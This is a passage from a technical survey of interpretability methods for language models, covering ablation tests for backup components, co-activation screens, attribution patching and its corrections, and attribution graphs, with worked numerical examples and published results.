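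A low dose can also miss a relation when another component carries the same signal. Three of the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied had two core neurons for judging whether a statement was true. At low doses, weakening both neurons together changed the later units by more than the sum of their separate effects, because when only one was weakened, the other still carried part of the signal.

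### What the researcher still has to guess

Conditional co-ablation requires the researcher to choose which set of concepts to remove. If she suspects that the model compensated for the loss of A, the obvious choice is A. If A is the backup, she has to remove whatever A replaces, which she may not know. Trying every other concept requires a joint removal for every pair, and finding a backup that responds only when two concepts fail requires one for every triple. The method therefore avoids a combinatorial search only when the researcher already has a hypothesis about what to remove.

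Most of these tests used attention heads, and the rest used mainly neurons. The same procedures could work with SAE features, because researchers can already remove a set of them without changing anything else at that point in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this by encoding the activation, setting the chosen features to zero, decoding the result and adding back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Removing nine features involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6%. This shows that the set matters, but the experiment did not test whether other features compensate for part of the loss.

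A search for backup features also has to include features that are inactive in the intact run, since removing the set may activate them. Ablating these features in the intact run would have no effect, so each needs to be ablated only once, after the set is removed.

### What to do with a null result

A researcher who finds no effect of A on B can proceed as follows:

1. Check that the test could have detected an effect. A has to be active on the prompts, B's readout has to respond to some other intervention, and the margin of error has to be small.
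2. Remove A again while holding the normalisation factors and the components between A and B at their original values. If B now changes, those components were compensating. Free them in small groups to find out which ones.
3. Add A to prompts where it is absent. If B responds, another route may have made A unnecessary on the original prompts.
4. Remove A and rank the other concepts by the growth in their effect on B. Then remove the highest-ranked ones together with A, and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects and with random sets of the same size.
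5. If A could be a backup, remove the concept it may replace and test A again.
6. Repeat any positive result at smaller doses. Compensation that appears at small doses belongs in a map of normal operation. If it appears only after near-complete removal, label the relation as conditional on that removal.
7. If every test is negative, record "no effect found" with the prompts, doses and removed sets, instead of entering a zero.

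## Co-activation statistics as a cheap screen before causal tests

Most of the tests for hidden relations start from a guess about which concepts to remove together. Without one, a researcher would have to consider every pair of features in the dictionary, about 134 million for an SAE with 16,384 features. She can shorten the list with a screen, a measurement that takes much less compute than a causal test and is used to select which pairs to test. The simplest screen measures co-activation, or how often two features are active on the same token or text, and requires no interventions.

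### Counting in one pass

The researcher runs the model over a body of text and lists the active features on each token. She then adds one to the counter for each feature on the list and one to the counter for each pair. If 100 features are active on each token, counting the pairs takes 4,950 additions per token, or about 50 billion for 10 million tokens.

The work of counting co-activations depends on how many features are active per token, not on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary ten times as large has a hundred times as many pairs, but if 100 features are still active per token, counting takes the same number of additions. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the work. A larger dictionary also requires more computation in the SAE's encoder, but this grows only linearly with the number of features.

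The same approach saves memory, because a sparse table needs counters only for pairs of features that have been active together. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) instead kept values for every pair of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. With 24,576 features per layer, there were more than 6 billion pairs, and storing four measures for each took about 100 GB. They avoided storing the 3 trillion activations from their 10 million tokens by updating running sums after each batch of 4,096 tokens. A full table for the 34-million-feature Claude dictionary would have about 10¹⁵ entries, so only a sparse table is practical at that size.

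The researcher also has to decide when a feature counts as active and how much text to treat as one unit. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as active if it reached at least 20% of its maximum activation. For the biology textbook, Winnicki and colleagues counted a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation on any token passed a threshold, and combined sentences into paragraphs and chapters. Larger units can link features that are active on different words, but they contain more features and therefore many more pairs.

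Even a large sample contains few co-activations for most pairs. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small, 86% of the pairs co-activated ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten co-activations may be spurious.

### Turning counts into a score

Frequent features meet many others by chance, so the raw count is a poor guide. Suppose A is active on a tokens, B on b tokens, and both on c of the N tokens in the sample. If the features were independent, they would meet about ab/N times. Three common scores allow for frequency in different ways:

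- Jaccard similarity = c / (a + b − c). This is the share of tokens with at least one of the features on which both are active.
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI) = log₂(cN / ab). It is 0 if the features meet as often as chance predicts, and each further point means twice as often.
- Correlation = (cN − ab) / √(a(N − a)b(N − b)). It is 1 if the features are active on exactly the same tokens, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they meet less often than expected. This version treats features as on or off, but researchers can also use their activations.

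The following counts are invented. In a sample of one million tokens, a feature for legal terms is active on 2,000. The table compares it with three other features.

| Other feature | Active on | Meetings | Expected | Jaccard | PMI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 400,000 | 840 | 800 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Formal tone | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.077 | 5.64 | 0.155 |
| A rare surname | 3 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 7.38 | 0.013 |

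The legal feature co-activates most often with the noun feature, but only 5% more often than chance predicts. All three scores rank formal tone far above nouns. However, PMI ranks the surname first based on a single co-activation, so researchers who use PMI should also require a minimum count.

Jaccard similarity has the opposite weakness, since it's low whenever one feature is much more frequent than the other. If a feature for French contracts is active only on tokens where the legal feature is active, and the legal feature is a hundred times as frequent, their Jaccard similarity is 0.01. Balcells and colleagues therefore also used two directional measures. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later feature is also active, and necessity is the share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier one is also active. Sufficiency is 1 in the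 contract example if the French feature is the earlier one.

They used these measures to look for AND and OR relations. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one mainly for Estonian place names. This could be an AND, but the counts would be the same if either layer-1 feature were enough on its own and the two always appeared together.

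#### Allowing for other features

In the first section's example, a contract in the prompt activates both legal terms and formal tone, although neither feature affects the other. Partial correlation measures what remains of a correlation after allowing for a third feature C:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

Suppose the features for legal terms and formal tone have a correlation of 0.30, and their correlations with a contract feature are 0.6 and 0.5. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so the contract feature explains the whole association. If the correlation between legal terms and formal tone were 0.50 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.29.

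Researchers can control for all other features at once by inverting the full correlation matrix, but ten times as many features then take about a thousand times as much computation. The method therefore suits a few thousand preselected features better than a whole dictionary. It also can't correct for a cause that the SAE doesn't represent. If A affects B only through C, controlling for C removes the association between A and B, which is correct for a map of direct effects but wrongly excludes the pair from a map of total effects.

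### Testing groups that are active together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used co-activation to find groups of features in Gemma 2 2B and then tested the groups by intervention. Their prompts asked about 10 countries, 11 words to translate and 8 verbs to transform. A typical prompt gave three countries with their capitals and asked for a fourth. The procedure for each prompt was:

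1. Keep the features that are among the five strongest in their layer on any token.
2. Link two features in adjacent layers if their activations over the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each connected group of the remaining features as a module.
5. Ablate each module and measure how much the model's predictions change.

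Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect. The researchers matched these to concepts, such as China, and to relations, such as "capital of". They then ablated the module for the concept or relation in a new question and amplified another in its place. When they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module, the model answered a question about China's language with "English", Nigeria's official language. The table shows how often the answer changed as intended.

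| Replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Modules worked better than single features. When Deng and colleagues intervened only on the most influential feature for each concept or relation, success rates on country facts fell from 96% to 83%, from 93% to 83%, and from 90% to 75%. Most modules were also fairly specific. Ablating the country modules left accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation, but ablating the verb modules lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation.

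These results are strong evidence that co-activation can find features that together affect the model's output, at least for country facts and translation. But the researchers still chose by hand which modules stood for which concept, and they combined several modules for some tasks. A correlation above 0.9 is also easy to reach within a short prompt, since two features active only on the same single token have a correlation of 1. Because the interventions changed whole modules, they don't show that any one feature in a module affects another.

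Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, reports a case in which a co-active group failed its causal test. Xu ran 2,000 examples through each model, recorded every head's largest attention weight at one token, and counted a head as active if this weight was above the head's own median. Xu then fitted a statistical model that predicts each head's state from the states of all the others, much as partial correlation does, and grouped the heads with the strongest links.

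For each model and type of text, Xu ablated one group and compared the rise in loss, the model's prediction error, with the average rise for five random groups of the same size.

| Model and text | Heads | Selected group | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
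| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

In the first four tests, removing the selected group did more damage than removing a typical random group. For Pythia on natural text, loss rose only slightly, but accuracy fell from 28% to 21%.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many MLPs. On natural text, the groups of heads that activated together were at first unrelated to the heads' known roles. Xu sorted the texts by the MLPs they used, and in one of the four resulting sets the groups matched the known roles better than in any of ten random divisions of the same texts, so the co-activation pattern was unlikely to be due to chance. Yet ablating the selected group improved the model's predictions, by 0.65 on that set of texts and by 1.25 on the others. Xu's explanation is that these heads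 mostly add noise to the output.

With only five random groups per test, a group no different from them would still have a 1 in 6 chance of doing the most damage. The consistent results across four tests are more convincing than any single result, although Xu used known head roles to help choose which groups to test. The more elaborate statistics may have been unnecessary. In the two models without experts, a measure computed on one pair of heads at a time matched the known roles about twice as well as they did, possibly because each head was defined as active on exactly half the examples, so there were no frequently active heads to correct for.

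Neither study measured interactions. A group can do more damage than a random one simply because its members have larger separate effects.

### Testing individual links

Balcells and colleagues tested links between individual features in GPT-2 small. For each of their four measures, they divided the range of scores into ten bins and drew ten feature pairs per bin from each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers, about 1,100 feature pairs per measure. They ablated the earlier feature, added back the SAE's reconstruction error and recorded how much the later feature changed. The average effect rose with the score for all four measures, most weakly for Jaccard similarity. The researchers describe the measures as at least weak indicators of causal effect and conclude that correlational links often, but not always, correspond to causal ones.

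Many of the strongest links are also of little interest for a concept map because they connect copies of the same concept. For example, a feature for "panic" in layer 0 had a close counterpart in each of the next five layers, with correlations of at least 0.96 from one layer to the next. The residual stream carries most directions forward, so removing the early copy will weaken the later one. Researchers who want relations between different concepts should merge such copies before ranking the links.

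*Causal Concept Graphs* attempts to go from correlations to arrows without testing every link. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, trained a small SAE with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. They kept the 64 most frequently active features and fitted a matrix W that predicts each feature from the others:

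minimise ‖C − CW‖² + λ₁ × (sum of the sizes of W's entries) + λ₂ × (penalty for cycles).

Each row of C holds the features' activations on one question. The second term removes weak links, and the third penalizes loops, so the remaining links can be drawn as arrows in a consistent order. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows, about 6% of the possible number.

To test a graph, the researchers set a feature to zero and measured the average change in the features its arrows point to. They did this for 20 features with many outgoing arrows and 20 random features, then divided the first group's effect by the second's. The average ratio was 5.65, compared with 3.38 when they chose the first group by how much its features' activations varied and 1.03 when they chose both groups at random.

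But this intervention takes place in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2. Setting a feature to zero there changes each prediction by the feature's activation times its coefficient in W, so the test mainly shows that features with many arrows have more influence within the graph. Many of the random features had no outgoing arrows and therefore no effect, which pushed the ratio to its upper limit of 10. The test also used the same questions as the fit.

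Intervening at layer 12 would not confirm the graph's arrows, because features in the same layer can't affect one another within a single forward pass. Researchers can still use the graph to choose which features to test together, but its arrows are not evidence of causal direction. To screen for cross-effects, researchers should count co-activations between features at different layers, as Balcells and colleagues did.

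### False alarms and misses

The most familiar source of false alarms is a common cause, such as the contract in the earlier example. Xu lists shared inputs and token positions among the reasons attention heads may be active together without performing the same function. Partial correlation removes some of these false alarms, and a causal test of each selected pair can catch the rest. Misses are harder to correct because the researcher never tests the pairs the screen rejects.

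#### Features that suppress each other

If feature A strongly suppresses feature B, the two are rarely active on the same token, so a screen for frequent co-activation rejects the pair. Researchers could instead look for unusually rare co-activation, but this requires a lot of text. Suppose each feature is active on one token in a thousand. In 10 million tokens, two independent features should co-activate about ten times, and the chance that they never do is about 1 in 22,000. Among 134 million pairs of such features, however, about 6,000 would never co-activate by chance alone. If each feature is active on one token in ten thousand, the expected number of co-activations is 0.1, and 90% of independent pairs never co-activate.

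For cross-effects, a direct test is often easier than using co-activation statistics. Ablating feature A once shows which later features rise, if the text contains something that activates them.

#### One concept split over several features

An SAE may split one concept across several features. Suppose a concept is present on the same 10,000 tokens where B is active, and five features each cover a separate fifth of them. A single feature for the concept would have a Jaccard similarity of 1 with B, but each of the five has only 0.2, so a screen with a threshold of 0.3 would reject them all. PMI is the same for each part as for the whole, because the split divides both the co-activation count and the feature's own count by five.

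Balcells and colleagues point out that single ablations can also miss the relation if the features can replace one another. Deng and colleagues grouped features before testing, which reduces this problem.

#### Features that the filter removes

Discarding very frequent features, as Deng and colleagues did, would remove the noun feature from the invented example. But frequent features can be important. When they ablated features above their frequency limit, the model's output became incoherent. Researchers who leave these features out of a map need to report the omission.

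#### Backups

A feature that becomes active only after another is ablated has no co-activations in the intact model, so a co-activation screen will miss the relation between the two, however much text it covers.

The known backup heads in GPT-2 small are partly active in the intact model, so co-activation can find them. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers. This ranking had a ROC-AUC of 0.93, almost as good as the 0.941 for conditional co-ablation, which requires two ablations of every candidate.

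Much of the co-activation result came from which layers the heads are in. All eight known backups are in layers 9 to 11, and the co-activation ranking tends to place heads in late layers higher. When the researchers compared only heads in those three layers, the co-activation score fell to 0.776, while the causal ranking's score fell only to 0.909.

Co-activation did badly on the earlier test by Gong and colleagues. For each method, they removed its top eight heads together with the name movers and measured the right name's lead. They then compared that lead with the one they got by removing the known backups instead of the method's top eight.

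| Choice of eight heads | Known backups included | Difference in lead, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.99 |
| Random | 0.25 on average | 1.24 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.79 |

Co-activation identified almost as many of the backup heads as the causal method did, but removing the group it selected reproduced the effect of removing the backups less well than removing a random group. The other five heads in its group are active together with the name movers for different reasons, and removing them changes the answer in other ways. A screen can therefore recover known labels well and still select a misleading group, so researchers should test the selected heads rather than treat the list as the result.

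### Frequent pairs and interacting pairs

A high co-activation score does not mean that two features interact strongly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, provide evidence of this from an SAE whose decoder also contains products of feature activations. An ordinary decoder represents "Starbucks" either with a feature of its own or as the sum of "star" and "coffee", which is also how it would represent a text that merely mentions both. PolySAE can add

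(activation of "star") × (activation of "coffee") × a learned direction,

which contributes only if both features are active. The full decoder has terms for pairs and triples. To keep their number manageable, it builds them from a small set of shared directions, which adds about 3% to the parameters of an SAE for GPT-2 small.

The strength of these learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together. The covariance of features in an ordinary SAE had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, as expected, because covariance itself largely measures joint activity. The low correlation for learned interactions suggests that ranking pairs by co-occurrence barely helps identify the ones that interact strongly. But these interactions concern how the SAE reconstructs activations at one layer, and the model's later layers may combine features differently.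 Koromilas and colleagues do report that steering along the learned directions moves the output toward the combined meaning, which is some evidence that the model uses them.

Co-activation is more reliable for showing which interactions are possible. If two features at the same layer are never active in the same text, their ablation interaction is zero on every text. At least one of them is already inactive, so ablating it changes nothing, and ablating both has the same effect as ablating only the other. A researcher mapping ablation interactions on a fixed set of texts can therefore drop all such pairs without missing any interactions. Co-activation has to be counted by text rather than by token, because features on different tokens can interact through attention.

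This rule doesn't apply to steering, which can add both features to a text that contains neither. It can also fail across layers, where ablating an early feature may activate a later one. The PolySAE result is a reason to sample widely among the pairs that do co-activate, instead of testing only the most frequent ones.

### Estimating what the screen missed

Running causal tests on the pairs that the screen selects shows how many are false alarms, but not how many real effects the screen missed. Researchers can estimate the misses by testing a random sample of the rejected pairs.

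Suppose a map covers 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs. The screen selects 5,000 of these, and causal tests confirm 1,500. The researcher then draws 1,000 of the 494,500 rejected pairs at random and finds a relation in six, or 0.6%:

- estimated misses = 0.006 × 494,500 ≈ 2,970
- share of relations found = 1,500 / (1,500 + 2,970) ≈ 34%.

Each rejected pair is unlikely to have a relation, but together the rejected pairs contain about twice as many relations as the screen found. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six relations found in the sample. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of relations among rejected pairs is about 0.2% to 1.3%, so the screen may have found between 19% and 58% of all relations. The selected pairs and the sample together took 6,000 tests, about 1% of the number needed to test every pair.

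Even if a sample contained no relations, the screen could still have missed many. If a researcher finds no relations in n tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. For 1,000 tests, this limit is 0.3%, or nearly 1,500 missed relations, which would be about half of all relations. To show that the screen found at least 90%, the researcher would need about 8,900 tests without a single relation.

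False positives matter more here than among the selected pairs because real relations are rarer. At a significance threshold of 0.05, 1,000 unrelated pairs would produce about 50 apparent relations, far more than the six in the example. At 0.001, they would still produce about one. The researcher should use a strict threshold and retest each positive result on new prompts.

She can learn more from the same number of tests by sampling separately from different score ranges, as Balcells and colleagues did. Suppose 20,000 of the rejected pairs scored just below the threshold. She tests 500 of these and finds 25 relations, then tests 500 of the other 474,500 and finds two.

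| Rejected pairs | Number | Relations in 500 tests | Estimated relations | Tests per relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 20 |
| All others | 474,500 | 2 | 1,900 | 250 |

Lowering the threshold to include the 20,000 pairs would find about 1,000 more relations with a reasonable amount of testing. For the remaining 1,900, she would do better with a different screen, because co-activation barely distinguishes those pairs from unrelated ones. The estimate of 1,900 is very uncertain because it is based on two cases.

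The audit can only find relations that its causal test can detect. If later components compensate for an ablation, the audit can miss a relation that the screen also missed, and the estimated share of relations found will then be too high. The researcher can check for this by retesting some of the sampled pairs with later components frozen or with a suspected backup removed.

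## Estimating effects from gradients and weights instead of interventions

Co-activation counts show which features are active together, but not how much a change in one would change another. Researchers can estimate this effect from the model's gradients, which requires a few runs per prompt, or from its weights, which requires no runs. Both methods need far less compute than intervening on every feature, but they miss some kinds of relation.

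### Attribution patching

The gradient of a readout with respect to a feature is a slope. It measures how much the readout would change per unit if the feature's activation changed slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the size of the planned change:

estimated effect = gradient × (new value − original value).

Suppose a feature has an activation of 6, and an answer's score rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation. Setting the feature to zero would change the score by an estimated 0.2 × (0 − 6) = −1.2. A single backward pass, the same calculation developers use in training, gives this slope for every earlier feature at once. If the new values come from a second prompt, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are. Exact patching would need a separate run for each activation, and in *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024)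 count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on a 1,024-token prompt.

The gradient can also be used to estimate effects for features that are inactive on the prompt. The estimated effect of steering along a feature's direction d is the dose times the dot product of d with the gradient. A researcher can therefore rank every feature in a dictionary by its estimated steering effect.

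Gradients save a lot of computation when there are many features and few readouts. Intervening on one feature measures its effect on every readout, which fills one row of the table. A backward pass from one readout estimates the effect of every feature on it, which fills one column. A table of 1,000 features by 1,000 features therefore needs 1,000 backward passes instead of 1,000 interventions, which saves little.

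The readout can be a feature. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) takes gradients from an SAE feature to find the attention heads that drive it. The readout can't be a judge's rating of generated text, because choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient. Attribution patching also can't detect interactions between features, because its estimate for changing two features together is always the sum of the two single estimates.

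### When the slope misleads

A slope describes only the effect of small changes, and the readout may respond differently to large ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which a feature with activation x produces an output of 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the output has levelled off at 0.993, and removing the feature lowers it to 0. But the slope there is only 0.034, so attribution patching would rate the feature as almost irrelevant.

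| Method | Estimated loss from removing the feature |
|---|---|
| Slope at x = 1 | 0.034 |
| Slope and curvature at x = 1 | 0.118 |
| Average of ten slopes between 0 and 1 | 0.983 |
| Actual removal | 0.993 |

The second row applies a correction from *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which splits the error into a quadratic term and a cubic remainder. The paper describes the quadratic term, which takes one more calculation, as larger than the remainder. In this example the remainder is much larger, because the curvature at one point doesn't describe such a large change. The third row uses integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path from the old value to the new one. This is accurate here but needs a backward pass for each step.

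Attention weights level off in the same way. In the earlier example where two concepts each add 6 to a token's attention score, removing one lowers the token's weight by 0.20, but the slope predicts a drop of only 0.004.

#### The corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

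The second correction in AtP\* deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −4, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 5, so the component no longer seems irrelevant.

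Kramár and colleagues compared how many runs different methods needed to find the components with the largest effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching did better than the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. Blocking layers helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. The comparison tested how well the methods ranked components, so it doesn't show that their estimates of effect sizes are accurate.

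#### Interaction-aware backpropagation

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, address redundancy inside attention. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens carry the values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher ablates the first token's score, its weight moves to the second token, which carries the same value, and the output stays at 1. The gradient is also zero:

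gradient for score j = sⱼ × sum over other tokens k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where s is a token's weight and g is the slope of the readout with respect to that weight. The first two tokens have the same g, and the third has no weight, so every term vanishes. This is the OR case within a single head. Edin and colleagues found it in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

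Their method makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It computes the attention gradient from flatter weights. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the gradient for the first score is only 0.005, and flattening raises it at least threefold.
- It holds the normalisation factor fixed.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the slope is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, which gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360.

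The benchmark used to test the method measures how much of a model's performance the selected connections preserve. The scores are averages over four models and several tasks.

| Method for ranking connections | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.56 |
| Interaction-aware backpropagation | 2.13 |

On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the estimates, the new method did about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that its main advantage may be in telling helpful components from harmful ones.

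Of the three changes, flattening the attention may contribute least. In a related test that rated the words of yes–no questions, the score for Gemma-2-2B was 0.59 with all three changes, 0.53 without flattening, 0.37 without fixed normalisation and 0.09 without the halving. Flattening also makes the estimate approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together, so it doesn't measure the same thing as a single ablation.

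#### How close the estimates come

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.838 between attribution patching and exact patching, rising above 0.95 among the largest 5% of estimates. Attribution patching is therefore more reliable for ranking the strongest effects than for ranking all of them.

Agreement between several estimates does not show that they match the effects of real interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several ways of rating SAE features and found that how well the methods agreed with one another did not predict how well they agreed with real interventions.

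### Drawing edges on one prompt

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used gradients to draw graphs of SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents … are". They wrote each activation as its SAE features plus the SAE's reconstruction error, which leaves the model's output unchanged but makes it possible to calculate a gradient for each feature. They kept the features with the largest estimated effects and then estimated the edges between them. For features u and d in neighbouring parts of the model,

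edge = change in u × slope of d with respect to u × slope of the readout with respect to d.

If u falls by 3, d falls by 0.5 for each unit that u falls, and the readout falls by 2 for each unit that d falls, then the edge from u to d is −3. An edge is therefore a cross-effect multiplied by the target feature's effect on one readout. Two features can be strongly related and still have no edge if the readout doesn't depend on the second. For features further apart, the calculation subtracts the effects of routes that pass through features in between.

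Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps. They tested the graphs by replacing everything outside them with average values, starting from layer 2. Fewer than 100 features and reconstruction errors preserved most of the model's performance on the task, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But some of that performance depended on the reconstruction errors, and removing those in the residual stream severely damaged it.

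Marks and colleagues also tested the selected features on a classifier that had learned to predict profession from data in which gender and profession always matched. They ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 89%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. This is good evidence that the method finds features that matter, but it doesn't test the edges.

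#### What attribution graphs hold fixed

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues use a simpler edge:

edge = activation of the source feature × connection strength.

The connection strength is the sum over all linear routes from the source's output direction to the target's input direction, either directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. MLPs, attention patterns and normalisation would normally make this strength depend on the activations, so the researchers replaced the MLPs with features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. They held the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt.

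With these fixed, each feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If two sources have activations of 4 and 2 and connection strengths of 0.5 and −0.3, their edges are 2 and −0.6, and the target's input is 1.4.

The edges are exact only for this simplified model. To check them against the real model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated along all paths in the graph. One layer after an intervention, the simplified and real models responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The difference grew with every further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions.

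#### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission is how the model computes its attention patterns. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to the correct option. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that information affects the answer through attention patterns. Their steering experiments also kept these patterns fixed, so they couldn't reveal the missing edges.

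How much freezing attention matters depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of swapping a model's whole activation for one from another prompt. But for a direction trained to produce a chosen change, the part of the effect that bypassed the intended route passed mostly through attention. A graph with fixed attention may therefore describe ordinary differences between prompts better than it describes steering.

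Adding attention to the graph brings back the combinatorial problem. An attention score depends on a query from one token and a key from another, so researchers would have to explain it in terms of pairs of features, one from each token.

The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity is part of the explanation. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Claude recognises a name, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. Researchers can add them by comparing a prompt about a known person with one about an invented person, but they have to suspect the suppression first.

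### Maps from weights alone

An attribution graph describes one prompt. To estimate a connection that holds for every prompt, researchers can use the weights:

V = (output direction of the source) · (input direction of the target).

If the source writes (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream and the target reads it with weights (1, 0.5), then V is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so each unit of the source's activation adds 1 to the target's input. In Ameisen's transcoder, a feature can write to several layers, so its output direction is the sum of what it writes before the target's layer. The propagation map that Ong and colleagues used to forecast side effects has a similar purpose, but they fitted it to recorded activations.

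This gives a value of V for every pair of features without running the model, but many of the values are meaningless in practice. Because the features' directions overlap, two features can have a large V even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

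They therefore multiplied each connection by a measure of co-activation:

reweighted connection = V × average(aₛ × aₜ) / average(aₜ),

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, and the averages cover a large sample of tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting tokens more heavily when the target is more active.

Suppose target B has activations of 0, 3 and 1 on three tokens. Source A has activations of 4, 2 and 2 and a connection of V = 2 to B. Source C has activations of 6, 0 and 0 and a connection of V = 5 to B. For A, the fraction is (0 + 6 + 2) / (0 + 3 + 1) = 2, so the reweighted connection is 2 × 2 = 4. For C, the fraction and the reweighted connection are both 0, because C and B are never active on the same token.

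After reweighting, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But the reweighted scores depend heavily on the co-activation statistics, and some pairs with a tiny V rank high because the two features are often active together. Like other scores based on co-activation, they also miss suppression.

The map is easier to interpret when it is restricted to a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues studied the 2,931 features in their 18-layer model that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit additions, and found most of the unweighted connections between them interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. V still covers only the direct route through the residual stream and omits routes through attention or other features.

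### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Weights give one connection strength for all contexts, but the effect of a direction can change from one context to the next. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. For a small step along a direction, they show that the increase in this probability is the product of three factors:

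effect per unit = capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

- Capacity is how much the step changes the logits relative to one another. Formally, it is the standard deviation of the logit changes, weighted by each token's probability.
- Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability. It is close to zero if the concept is very unlikely or almost certain.
- Alignment is the correlation between the logit changes and membership of the concept's tokens. It is negative if the step mainly promotes other tokens.

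Suppose capacity is 1.5, P is 0.2 and alignment is 0.5. Responsiveness is then √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and the effect is 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3 per unit. A step of 0.1 therefore raises the concept's probability by about 3 percentage points. If P were 0.01 and the other factors stayed the same, responsiveness would be about 0.1 and the effect would be about a quarter as large.

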